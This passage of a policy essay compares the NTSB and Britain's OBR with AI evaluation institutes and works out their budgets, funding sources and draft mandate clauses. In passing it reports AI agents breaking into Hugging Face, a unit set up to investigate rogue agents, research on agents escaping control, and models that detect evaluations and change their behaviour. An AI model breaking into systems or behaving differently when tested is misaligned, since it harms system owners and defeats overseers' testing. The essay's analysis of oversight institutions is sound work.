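The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports that recipients accepted 80.5 per cent of the agency's recommendations in 1988 and 82.2 per cent in 2008, and that the rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in the intervening years.

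These are probably running totals since 1967 rather than annual results. The Department of Transportation completed 70 recommendations in 2005 and only 40 in 2007, yet the acceptance rate fell by just 0.2 percentage points. Because a running total averages good and bad years together, it would fall only slowly if a new Secretary stopped cooperating.

Accepting a recommendation is also easy to confuse with carrying it out. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) reported that recipients had "implemented" 82 per cent of more than 12,100 recommendations, and that 989 were still open. If the 82 per cent covered only closed recommendations, recipients had carried out about 75 per cent of all recommendations. The NTSB's table does not show which total it used.

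More recent figures support the same conclusion. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page shows that in 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations after acceptable action and 9 after unacceptable action. The success rate among these closures was 88 per cent, but this excludes recommendations that nobody has yet acted on.

The rate is good evidence that organisations take the NTSB seriously even though it cannot compel them. The rate does not show how many lives the changes saved, or whether organisations would have made them anyway. The NTSB itself decides whether a response is acceptable, and it can accept a different remedy from the one it proposed. It could also raise the rate by recommending only cheap and popular changes, though there is no sign that it does.

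The rate also doesn't show how long a change took. NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight priority recommendations. Two that it closed as acceptable date from 2009, judging by their reference numbers. In April 2026, the NTSB closed the maintenance recommendations it had made after a seaplane crash in September 2022, according to its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*.

The Washington collision shows the limits of this system. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in January 2026. *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026), published in July, complained that serious safety gaps remained. The NTSB had also objected to a House bill because the bill did not fully adopt several of the recommendations, including one to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. This open campaigning gives the NTSB a stake in its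 own remedies, but it is easier to defend than a campaign based on a prediction because everyone agrees that the accident took place.

### What could transfer from the NTSB

The duty to answer is the NTSB's most useful feature for AI evaluation, and Britain or the United States could adopt it without creating a regulator. AISI's tests can lead to ministerial letters, speeches or nothing. A law could require the responsible minister to answer each serious finding in writing and give reasons for any decision not to act. Ninety days would be too long, since AISI found a large improvement in Mythos Preview after one month. A better deadline would be two weeks or the model's planned release date, whichever came first.

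The minister would answer to Parliament, and the evaluator could still publish its evidence without proposing a law. This would also fit the current proposals to separate testing from enforcement. But the duty would do little if ministers could stop the evaluator from publishing the finding or formally sending it.

The NTSB's methods depend on conditions that AI evaluators rarely have. Crash investigators examine events that have already happened, and the law gives them access to the wreckage, the recorders and the operator's records, so they can compare a broken part with its maintenance log. An AI tester usually needs the developer's permission to use the model, and has to estimate what it might do later in conditions the tester has not seen. Two competent teams may therefore agree on the test scores but disagree about the danger.

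Investigating an AI system that has already caused damage is closer to investigating a crash. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in presumably left computer records. An investigator with a legal right to obtain them could reconstruct the sequence of events, much as the NTSB reconstructs a flight. An evaluation body could do this work if Parliament or Congress gave it that right, but the work differs from testing models before release and would need its own staff.

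### Budget forecasting and the bar on alternative policies

Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the OBR must take account of relevant government policies but "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". If the Chancellor raises income tax, the OBR can estimate how much the increase will bring in and whether the government will meet its borrowing targets, but it cannot report that a higher sales tax would bring in the same sum with less harm to growth.

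The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) cannot assess opposition manifestos, although its Dutch counterpart does, as the OBR's page *are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies* explains. This restriction keeps the OBR out of arguments between parties, but it favours whichever party is in power, because only the government gets official estimates for its plans. Parliament discussed a change in 2014, and a Treasury review recommended against one in 2015. The Treasury had an interest in the outcome, since a change would have helped ministers' opponents.

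Within this limit, the Act gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does its work, and the OBR lists its methods, judgements and publications among the things it controls. It must also publish forecasts twice each financial year, so a minister who told it to stop would be asking it to break the law. The American AI center has no comparable protection.

The OBR also has a right of access "at any reasonable time" to all government information that it reasonably requires (Treasury Committee, *The Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026). Officials must explain the information if the OBR asks. The government can still avoid scrutiny by leaving its plans vague. According to Brusnahan's *OBR* (2026), the OBR told MPs in November 2026 that much of the recent Budget was not detailed enough to assess accurately.

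In September 2022 ministers announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. A 2024 law made the OBR harder to bypass by requiring an independent OBR assessment alongside any major tax or spending measure.

The Treasury funds the OBR, even though the OBR judges the Treasury's plans. The budgets usually cover several years, which gives the OBR some protection against a sudden cut after an unwelcome forecast. As a separate safeguard, the Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss any of the three people who lead the OBR's forecasting.

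### The OBR's difficulties since 2025

On 26 November 2025 outsiders accessed the OBR's forecast before the Chancellor presented her Budget. The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026) reports that the OBR's non-executive members carried out an urgent review with help from Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre. He joined the oversight board a year later.

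The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a new chair, the economist Jonathan Haskel, and the committee approved him in July 2026. The committee can veto an unsuitable candidate but cannot make a Chancellor nominate someone promptly. The OBR had only 55 staff in March 2026 and one of its three leading posts was empty, so this was a long time for it to go without a permanent chair.

The OBR had already faced complaints about its forecasts and influence before the breach. The Treasury Committee began an inquiry in December 2025. Its report, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), warned politicians not to blame the OBR for hard choices caused by weak public finances. It rejected fundamental changes to the OBR's independence but recommended an additional ten-year forecast. Ministers have a reason to attack the OBR because a lower growth forecast may force the Chancellor to raise taxes or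 cut spending to meet the government's own targets. An AI evaluator whose results could delay a profitable model should expect similar attacks from companies and from ministers who want their investment.

### What could transfer from the OBR

The veto on dismissals is the simplest feature for Britain to copy. The Treasury Committee suggested that the argument for it might also apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. If the Commons committee that questions AISI had the same power, a Prime Minister could not remove AISI's director over an unwelcome result without its consent. The United States could not easily do the same, because its constitution limits Congress's role in dismissing executive officials.

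AISI could also adopt the OBR's duty to review the accuracy of its past forecasts each year. That duty would give AISI's directors a reason to put numbers on warnings like the one they sent Andy Burnham in November, and to explain any mistakes later.

The bar on alternative policies should not be copied word for word, because it could stop AISI from doing useful technical work. If testers find that a model helps with cyberattacks, they should be able to compare two safeguards and report which works better. A better version would allow comparisons of technical remedies but stop AISI from assessing whether Britain should license developers, tax them or leave them alone. AISI would then have a clear reason to decline if a minister asked it to endorse a bill.

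The OBR's right to information would be much harder to reproduce because it covers information that the government already holds. An AI evaluator needs models and records that belong to private companies, many of them abroad. The OBR also measures the public finances against the government's published targets, and AISI has no equivalent official limit on AI risk to compare its results with.

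## How much money the work needs and who should provide it

The Office of Technology Assessment and the OBR spent most of their money on analysts. An AI evaluation body also has to pay for computing, secure rooms and specialists whom AI companies want to hire. Its costs depend on how many models it tests and, even more, on how many kinds of danger it tests them for.

### What governments spend now

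The table gives every budget in US dollars. In late October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, or $1.34 to the pound. The Straits Times converted the same sum to S$205.2 million, which implies about S$1.27 to the US dollar. The Japanese figure uses the rate in the Cabinet Office's April plan, about ¥200 to the pound. The Canadian and European figures use assumed round rates of C$1.40 to the US dollar and $1.17 to the euro.

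| Body | Budget in US dollars | Headcount | Funding period | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (AISI) | $88 million a year (£66 million), before the October 2026 addition | More than 100 technical staff | Several years | Testing advanced models, research on safeguards and control, criminal misuse |
| United States (CAISSI) | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Less than a third of AISI's | One year at a time | Testing models, guidance, assessing foreign AI, opposing foreign regulation |
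| European Union (AI Office) | No confirmed annual figure; set-up funding of $54 million (€46.5 million), unconfirmed | More than 140, over 40 of them in AI safety | Unknown | Enforcing the AI Act, testing models, supporting innovation |
| Japan (J-AISI) | $59 million (¥8.8 billion), one-off and shared with related work | About 30 in March 2026 | To March 2027 | Test methods and tools, with advanced models and certification being added |
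| Canada (CAISI) | $7 million a year on average (C$10 million) | No official figure confirmed | Five years from 2024 | Research on AI safety |
| Singapore (Digital Trust Centre) | No annual figure; set-up grant of $39 million (S$50 million) | No official figure confirmed | From 2022, end unknown | Testing, safe model design |
| France (Inria and LNE) | No official figure confirmed | No official figure confirmed | Unknown | New tests and regular test campaigns |

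Only Britain, the United States and Canada have published something close to a yearly budget. Canada's average is near the American appropriation. Japan's figure, which appears to be second only to Britain's, is a one-off sum.

Mint compares AISI's £66 million with the $10 million appropriation. Britain's $88 million is nearly nine times that appropriation and just under six times the $15 million total that includes the loan.

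The ratio of six was more accurate for the 2026 financial year, when the center could spend the loan. That year ended on 30 September, so nine is now closer unless some of the loan is left over. Both ratios understate the gap because they leave out AISI's access to publicly funded computing.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it gave testing the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That estimate looks too high. Federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, which would put the figure nearer $350 million.

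### An itemised estimate for the American center

The Institute for Progress also published the most detailed public estimate of what the American center needs. It listed the center's tasks from the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's 2025 statement, then used conversations with people at evaluation organisations and comparisons with peers such as AISI to estimate the staff each task would need. It estimated that a limited center would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

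The first four amounts below come directly from the estimate. The others follow from its percentages and its total.

| Item in the $84 million version | Cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
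| Leadership and support staff | About $12.7 million |
| Other overhead | About $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | About $7.1 million |
| Computing | About $5.7 million |

Building tests and standards costs nearly twice as much as running the tests, and AISI's experience suggests that building costs will stay high. The Institute for Progress expects them to fall, because a finished set of tests could last "many years" before it needs major updates. But about a month after a model first completed AISI's simulated network attack, a newer version was completing it in most attempts. A test that a model usually passes can't measure much further improvement, so the builders have to start on a harder one.

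The $84 million also pays for work outside an evidence function, since the fourth item includes helping American companies succeed and making American standards the global default. Removing that item and reducing the other costs in proportion lowers the estimate to about $68 million. People at evaluation organisations have an interest in generous budgets, but the estimate may be too low in places because it has no separate line for laboratories or secure facilities.

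### Why the work is expensive

The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 for each post, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Benefits, offices and other running costs bring the total to about $350,000. At that cost, the center's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and nothing else. The $350,000 figure is too high for an administrator and too low for a senior researcher, whom the center would have to hire under special pay rules.

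**Computing.** *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in science, mathematics and software by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. It covers models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. Each year, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10, while the price of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

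Both can be true because newer models process far more text to reach an answer. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill is ten times as high. Evaluation bodies mostly face the rising price because their job is to test the newest models. Some runs of the software benchmark already cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles.

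The range of three to 18 is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark. They also left out newer, probably more expensive tests in which models act for hours. They ask evaluators to publish what their tests cost. AISI and the American center could easily do this, which would give legislators better evidence for setting budgets.

Some dangers have to be measured through experiments with people rather than by asking a model questions. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers can give harmless tasks to two groups of people and let only one group use the model. They have to recruit, pay and supervise the participants and rent a laboratory, and a result may take months. The Institute for Progress expects the American center to share the development of chemical and biological tests with the energy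 and homeland security departments, which would move some of the cost from the center's budget to theirs.

**Secure facilities.** A developer may refuse to hand over an unreleased model unless the testers can protect it from theft. Classified tests also need approved rooms, separate computers and staff with security clearance. An institute pays for most of this before it tests anything, and it pays nearly the same whether it tests two models or twenty.

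**Outside grants** let an institute use expertise that it could not hire. AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025 for research on subjects such as preventing misuse. The UK government presented the fund partly as a way to increase the adoption of AI, so a grant programme can have a promotional purpose even when it funds safety research.

### A budget for twelve releases in three risk areas

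Suppose a new institute tests twelve model releases a year for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. Twelve is realistic. AISI has tested more than 30 models, or about a dozen a year since it opened, according to the latest accounts of DSIT, its host ministry until 2026.

The cost of a post and the number of support staff come from the Institute for Progress. The other assumptions are illustrative.

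- Each post costs $350,000 a year.
- Each risk area needs 12 people to build and replace tests, however many models companies release.
- Testing one release in one area takes six people a month.
- The institute has one manager or support worker for every six technical staff.
- Computing costs $100,000 for each release in each area. At $10 per million tokens, this would pay for ten exercises as large as AISI's network simulation, which allowed ten attempts of 100 million tokens.
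- Expert and laboratory studies cost $1.5 million a year in each area.
- Secure facilities cost $2 million a year, plus $1 million for each area.
- Grants cost $1 million a year in each area.
- The institute keeps a reserve of 10 per cent.

The second column doubles the number of releases, which is workload growth. The third doubles the number of risk areas, which is remit growth.

| | 12 releases, 3 areas | 24 releases, 3 areas | 12 releases, 6 areas |
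|---|---|---|---|
| Tests (one release in one area) | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| People building tests | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| People running tests | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| Managers and support staff | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Staff cost | $22.1 million | $29.4 million | $44.1 million |
| Computing | $3.6 million | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Expert and laboratory studies | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Secure facilities | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $8.0 million |
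| Grants | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Reserve | $3.8 million | $4.9 million | $7.4 million |
| **Total** | **$42.0 million** | **$54.0 million** | **$81.7 million** |

Doubling either the number of releases or the number of risk areas doubles the number of tests to 72. But doubling releases adds $12 million (29 per cent) to the cost, while doubling risk areas adds almost $40 million (95 per cent), because less of the existing work can be reused. A simulated company network can be used again on the next twelve models, but testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen takes different specialists, tests and laboratories.

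This result depends mostly on the assumption that extra releases need no extra test builders. If faster progress made the tests obsolete sooner, so that doubling the releases required 50% more builders, the total would be $62 million instead of $54 million. Expanding the remit would cost less where a new area resembled an existing one. For example, fraud specialists could probably reuse some of the cyber team's methods.

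Computing is the least predictable cost. If its price tripled in a year, which is the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found, the original institute would need $50 million. If the price rose 18-fold, the institute would need $109 million, and computing would cost more than the staff. Without the extra money, it would have to run fewer attempts or test fewer models.

With six areas, the budget comes close to AISI's actual $88 million. AISI covers roughly that many subjects, so this is a useful check on the assumptions, although AISI's free computing makes the comparison inexact. With one area, the institute would need about $15 million, the most the American center could spend in 2026. With two, it would need just under $29 million, slightly more than the $28 million that Gates and Szakal say the President requested for 2027. The center's remit already includes cyber, biological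 and chemical risks, as well as standards and foreign competition.

### Comparing the sources of money

| Source | How stable it is | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Low, since each year brings a new decision | Politicians can punish an unwelcome finding quickly |
| Multi-year settlement | Fairly high, unless ministers reopen it | Much the same, but slower |
| Company fees | Depends on how many companies submit models | The institute needs companies to keep coming back |
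| Loan | Low, since the money stops and repayments begin | Small, unless the lender chooses the work |
| Company-supplied credits | Low, since the donor can stop | The institute depends on a company it tests |

Annual appropriations make hiring difficult, because a director who wants to hire a biologist cannot promise that the job will exist in a year. Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills when the 2027 financial year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A temporary law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, and the American center is probably in a similar position. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for the center. Annual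 decisions do let legislators respond to events that come too late for a budget request. Officials prepared the 2027 request before the release of Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Progress.

**Multi-year settlements.** According to the Centre for Future Generations, the British government had committed by autumn 2024 to keeping AISI's yearly funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030. That is a much better basis for hiring. But a flat budget buys less each year if the price of testing rises, so a long settlement should come with a review of computing costs. A long settlement also doesn't protect an institute from reorganisation. Computer Weekly reported that after Andy Burnham disbanded AISI's host ministry, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party, warned that a new department would take 12 months to get going. He reckoned three generations of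 advanced models would appear in that time.

Neither AISI nor the American center is known to charge companies for tests, so the case for fees is theoretical. The original institute in the worked budget would have to charge $3.5 million per release to cover its costs. A large developer could afford this, but a small one might not be able to, and nobody would pay for tests of a foreign open model.

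A fee per test also matches the institute's costs poorly, because most of its spending is fixed and each additional release adds only about $1 million. If companies withheld three of the twelve models, the institute would lose $10.5 million in fees but save only $3 million. Where testing is voluntary, its managers would therefore have a strong reason to keep developers happy. A compulsory annual levy on all large developers, paid to the treasury, would avoid most of this problem because a company would owe the same amount whether or not it liked its results. But the levy would require a law, and companies that pay for an institute tend to expect a say in how it works.

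The Technology Modernization Fund, which lent the American center $10 million, lends to many federal agencies. From February 2024 it required them to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If the earlier rule applied to the center, the center owes at least $5 million, or half of its annual appropriation. The fund's income is erratic. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2021 and took back $100 million in 2024, and both chambers now propose $5 million for 2027. The fund could not make many more loans as large as the center's.

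The loan's one advantage was that its purpose was narrower than the center's remit. The loan covered evaluation tools, tests of models and safeguards, technical research, and advice on safe use by federal agencies.

**Credits and other company support.** Giving an institute free access to a model it is testing creates little conflict of interest, because the institute needs that access anyway. General credits create more conflict. Those that OpenAI and Anthropic offered for Britain's biosecurity work are nominally worth up to three times AISI's annual budget, and would tie researchers to the donors' products.

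AISI also gets some money from companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that OpenAI would give £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme for research on making AI act as people intend. Microsoft and others also contributed, bringing the total to more than £27 million. The grants go to outside researchers, not AISI's testers. Losing a fifth of a flagship programme's funding after publishing a bad result about OpenAI would still embarrass AISI. Ministers could remove the problem by replacing the £5.6 million with public money, which would take less than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget.

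A multi-year settlement from taxpayers is the best way to fund an institute's fixed costs, which are about $30 million a year in the worked budget. The additional $1 million for each release could come from an annual appropriation or a levy, so that a busy year would not take money from long-term research. The technology industry may well prefer taxpayers to cover all of it. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK recalls asking for more AISI funding before the October Budget and welcomes the £120 million as a win.

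### Does scarcity enforce focus?

Some people would deliberately keep evaluation bodies' budgets small so that they have to choose the tests that matter most. The Institute for Progress's $26 million version of the American center gives this idea some support, because it would still test new models for the most serious risks and would drop hackathons and joint projects with the military's research agency. But that plan describes how a sensible director would spend a small budget, and directors do not set the remit.

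In the United States, the administration added foreign AI adoption, Chinese propaganda and resistance to foreign regulation to the center's work while its appropriation stayed at $10 million. The lack of money did not stop officials from adding tasks, but it probably meant that staff did each one less thoroughly.

The opposite fear is that an underfunded institute will take any task that brings in money. This could easily happen in the United States, where the center could sell evaluation work to other agencies. Suppose a department offered $2 million a year to have its office chatbots checked. That would equal a fifth of the center's appropriation, and a director short of money would find it hard to refuse, even if the best testers had to leave their work on cyberattacks. The Institute for Progress mentions such sales as a stopgap but considers them too piecemeal to support even a limited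 center.

Japan's J-AISI comes closest to being an example of an institute taking on extra work for money. It was short of people and money, and its large supplementary budget came with certification, industrial competitiveness and many other tasks. But the government chose those tasks, and nothing published shows that J-AISI accepted them to get the budget. Canada's institute has about as little money as the American center and has largely kept to research. Its basic funding is set for five years, which may have reduced its need to look for new work.

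Ample funding has not kept AISI's remit fixed, since ministers added criminal misuse in 2025. In the October 2026 Budget, though, the government funded other bodies to take on new tasks, including one that could easily have gone to AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. AISI already studies how agents escape control, but it had no financial need to compete for the work.

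The evidence somewhat favors the fear that scarce funding attracts unsuitable tasks over the hope that it enforces focus, though a handful of countries is too few to be conclusive. Either way, a minister who adds a subject should have to show what it costs. In the worked budget, each new risk area needs about $13 million a year. If a new area comes with only $3 million, the institute has to take the other $10 million from its existing tests.

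## Which mandate clauses and incentives keep a body on evidence

An evaluation body can end up with unsuitable work because a minister imposes it or because its own officials want it. Each cause needs a different safeguard, so it matters which one is more common.

### Why agencies change their work

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials want the largest total budget possible, because pay, reputation and power usually grow with it. An agency also offers the legislature all its output for a single sum, so legislators cannot easily buy a little less. In his example, a competitive industry would produce 100 units of a service and a budget-maximising agency about 167. The extra 67 units cost more than they are worth to the public, and the agency covers the shortfall with the surplus value of the first 100.

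Niskanen also expected officials to spend much of their time promoting demand for their own service. In an AI institute, that would mean exaggerating the dangers that justify its tests. It would not mean promoting AI products, which American officials have asked their center to do.

Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, objected that such theories describe officials' interests vaguely and treat every agency as a hierarchy that delivers a service. He also distinguished the money an agency spends on itself from the money it passes on, which benefits its managers much less. In his later "bureau-shaping" theory, senior officials care most about interesting, high-status work. They will give up routine duties, and even part of their budget, to run a small expert unit close to the centre of power.

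*Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) tested this theory on the British reforms that moved many government services into separate agencies from 1988, using interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials. Contrary to the theory, some of the officials enjoyed management, and politicians had done more than officials to create the new agencies. The sample came from only four departments, and people can misremember their motives, but the finding about politicians is a good reason not to explain every reorganisation by what officials want.

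In a 1978 book quoted by The New York Sun, the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that government executives' main motive was "the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets". He later collected cases of agencies that refused work. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) recounts two of them: the FBI resisted investigating narcotics, and the US Navy neglected the transport of military supplies by sea. Both tasks suited the agencies' skills and could have increased their budgets, but new work can blur an agency's sense of mission and give it more ways to fail. In a review of Wilson's book, the policy consultant davekasten adds a case that is very hard to reconcile with Niskanen: the Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, which was two-thirds of its budget.

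None of the AI institutes clearly fits Niskanen's prediction. Japan's large expansion comes closest, but the Cabinet Office, not J-AISI, wrote the plan. AISI's directors sent their warning letter to the Prime Minister a month after AISI received its extra £120 million, so the letter cannot have been the reason for the increase.

Dunleavy's theory describes AISI's position well. AISI is a fairly small expert body with access to the Prime Minister, and the government gave the more routine work of finding and repairing weaknesses to others. But ministers made that choice, and there is no public evidence that AISI's managers asked for it.

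Wilson's account fits the Office of Technology Assessment best, because its second director wanted to choose his own subjects and his successor avoided controversy. It fits the American center poorly. The center has accumulated tasks and is not known to have refused any, probably because an agency cannot refuse work when a minister can rewrite its duties in a press release.

Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* argues that officials who want bigger budgets do not necessarily produce an oversized agency, because the outcome depends heavily on the legislature they bargain with. The AI cases also suggest that the people overseeing an agency matter. Ministers and White House officials made most of the known changes of remit, so a mandate that restrains only the institute's staff would not address the main cause of those changes.

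### Why rewarded announcements crowd out careful tests

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job much better than another. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure, and drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

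In a two-task version of their model, an employee's pay is w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where β is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are imperfect signals of the effort put into each task, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards attached to those signals. If x₂ is mostly noise, a high α₂ would reward luck, so the employer has to keep it low. But a high α₁ would then draw effort away from the second task. The employer may therefore do best to pay only the fixed salary.

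Suppose an institute's team has ten weeks to divide between announcements and careful tests. The first two weeks of announcements are worth 4 points each to the public, because people need to hear the results, and each further week is worth 1. Each week of careful testing is worth 3 points, but the minister cannot tell a careful test from a careless one.

| Reward | Weeks' work on announcements | Weeks' work on tests | Value to the public |
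|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, and staff use their own judgement | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Praise or money for each announcement | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| The same reward, and staff work 20 per cent harder | 12 | 0 | 18 |

The reward makes the team busier but halves the value of its work. The team would have to do 26 weeks' work in ten weeks to match the 32 points with announcements alone.

The fixed salary gives the best result only if staff want to test well. That is plausible for researchers who could earn more at an AI company. Dunleavy (2019) notes in *The bureaucracy as an interest group* that some organisations with a specific mission attract only people who care about the work itself. That assumption is less plausible for an official on a one-year loan from another ministry.

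Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating work that is easy to measure from work that is hard to measure, and assigning each to different jobs. An institute could give its communications staff targets, such as publishing every report on time, and give its testers no publicity targets. It could also make it easier to see whether testers are careful by asking a foreign institute to repeat a few of their tests each year, without telling them which ones.

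The same problem arises with whole budgets. Ting modelled a legislature that cannot see how an agency divides its effort between two tasks. If the agency wants less of both tasks than the legislature does, one agency with a reward for succeeding at both may work best. If the agency favors one task more than the legislature does, it can shift money to that task, and the legislature does better with two agencies and two budgets. The American center's request for 2027 puts testing and the promotion of American AI into the same $17 million increase. If Congress cares more about testing than the administration does, it should at least fund testing and promotion separately.

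Ting's model leaves out any savings from doing two tasks together. This omission matters a lot where cyber and biological testers share secure rooms and computers, but much less for testing and promotion, which share very little.

### Six clauses and a hard case for each

| Clause | Failure it should prevent | Whom it mainly restrains |
|---|---|---|
| List of covered risks | The institute covers too many subjects thinly | Ministers and the institute |
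| List of exclusions | The institute promotes AI or joins political disputes | Ministers and the institute |
| Bar on licensing | Testing turns into regulation | Ministers and regulators |
| Publication duty | Officials suppress unwelcome findings | Ministers and security officials |
| Required response | Ministers ignore serious findings | Ministers |
| Dated review | New tasks arrive without money or an end date | Ministers |

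**Covered risks.** A clause could read:

> The Institute shall test advanced AI systems for risks of mass casualties or serious damage to essential services. These risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting outside the control of the people responsible for them.

Suppose a popular chatbot persuades thousands of people to stop taking their medicine. No one has attacked anything, and each case looks like a private misfortune, but the deaths could add up to mass casualties. The words "these include" allow the institute to measure how persuasive the chatbot is, while a health regulator decides what to do about it. A closed list would rule the test out. Open wording does require someone to judge doubtful cases, and the director should do this and publish the reasons.

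**Exclusions.** Some subjects need a plain prohibition:

> The Institute shall not promote the sale or use of AI systems, judge which lawful opinions they may express, or recommend for or against legislation. It may compare technical safeguards.

A hard case is a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Cantonese. If the clause excluded "bias", as British ministers did in 2025, a cautious manager might drop the test comparing the two languages because it concerns unequal treatment of different groups. The wording above allows the test because it excludes judgements about opinions rather than a type of measurement. The clause's final sentence keeps the prohibition narrower than the OBR's.

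Wilson's cases suggest that exclusions can also give a director legal grounds to refuse a minister. But a timid director could use them as an excuse not to test a model the government favours, so the institute should publish its reasons whenever it declines a request.

**Licensing.** The bar has to reach other public bodies as well as the institute:

> The Institute may not license, approve, fine or ban an AI system. No public body may treat a favourable test result as the Institute's approval.

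Government purchasing could undermine this clause. The American center has agreed to help the agency that buys for the federal government evaluate AI systems. If that agency bought only models that scored above 80 on the center's tests, the center would in effect decide who could sell to the government without issuing a licence, and the clause's wording does not prevent this. The buyer should have to set and publish its own minimum score and accept equivalent tests from other laboratories. A company that lost a contract would then have a dispute with the buyer rather than the center.

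The US Food and Drug Administration is evidence against any such bar. It both reviews AI medical devices and can order them off the market, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives it the top rating for accountability among six arrangements for governing AI. But the agency mostly reviews narrow systems that its experts can still understand, and companies must submit them by law. An institute that depends on companies' consent has more to lose by becoming an enforcer.

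**Publication.** This clause needs the most careful drafting:

> Within 60 days of a model's first release to any customer, the Institute shall publish what it tested and how, what it found, and what the tests could not show. It may withhold only details that would help someone carry out an attack or would expose an intelligence source. It shall send the full report to the responsible committee of the legislature.

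Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that runs much of the web, and the flaw is still unrepaired on day 60. The institute could report that the model finds such flaws without identifying this one. But a security official might argue that even the model's score would help attackers choose a model, and under the wording above, the official could win. The clause therefore needs another sentence: "An overall score or conclusion is not such a detail." That sentence would have made an instruction to stop publishing, like the one reported in the United States, unlawful.

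The words "any customer" matter for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. The duty to report what the tests could not show matters because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect evaluations and change their behaviour. Testers who report good behaviour should say whether they checked for this.

**Response.** The clause asks for a decision and leaves its content to the minister:

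> The minister shall send the committee a decision, with reasons, within 14 days of receiving a finding that the Institute marks as serious, or before the model's release if that is sooner. The minister shall publish the decision and reasons with the Institute's report.

The difficult case is a dangerous open model from abroad that thousands of people have already downloaded, because no minister can recall it. The minister could still warn hospitals, pay for repairs or decide to do nothing, and the clause would make that choice public. The clause works less well for a warning about the distant future, because a minister can reply that the government is monitoring the situation. A minister who gives that reply should also have to give the date of the next decision.

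Rost uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can see what someone does, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. The publication clause meets the first condition, and the response clause meets the second. Neither clause imposes consequences, so those still have to come from legislators, voters or a separate regulator.

**Dated review.** The last clause applies before the institute starts a new kind of work:

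> Before giving the Institute a new kind of task, the minister shall publish the task's yearly cost, the source of the money and any existing work that will stop. The task ends after two years unless the committee renews it. In an emergency, the Institute may begin at once, and the minister shall publish this information within 30 days.

A minister could avoid the review by calling a new task an extension of an old one, so the law should define a task as new if it needs different specialists, different methods or a different kind of responsibility. Running a few tests to see whether the government's office chatbots leak citizens' data would extend existing work, because the cyber team already has the people and methods to attack a chatbot. Guaranteeing that every department's chatbot is fit for daily use would be a new task, because it requires continuous inspection and makes the institute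 responsible for failures.

If a legislature could pass only two of the six clauses, it should choose the publication duty and the dated review. They restrain the people who have redirected or silenced these institutes, and enforcing them takes little technical judgement. A committee can easily see that a report is late or that a minister has not published a cost, but would find it much harder to establish that a test strayed outside a list of risks.

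### Staff, access and second jobs

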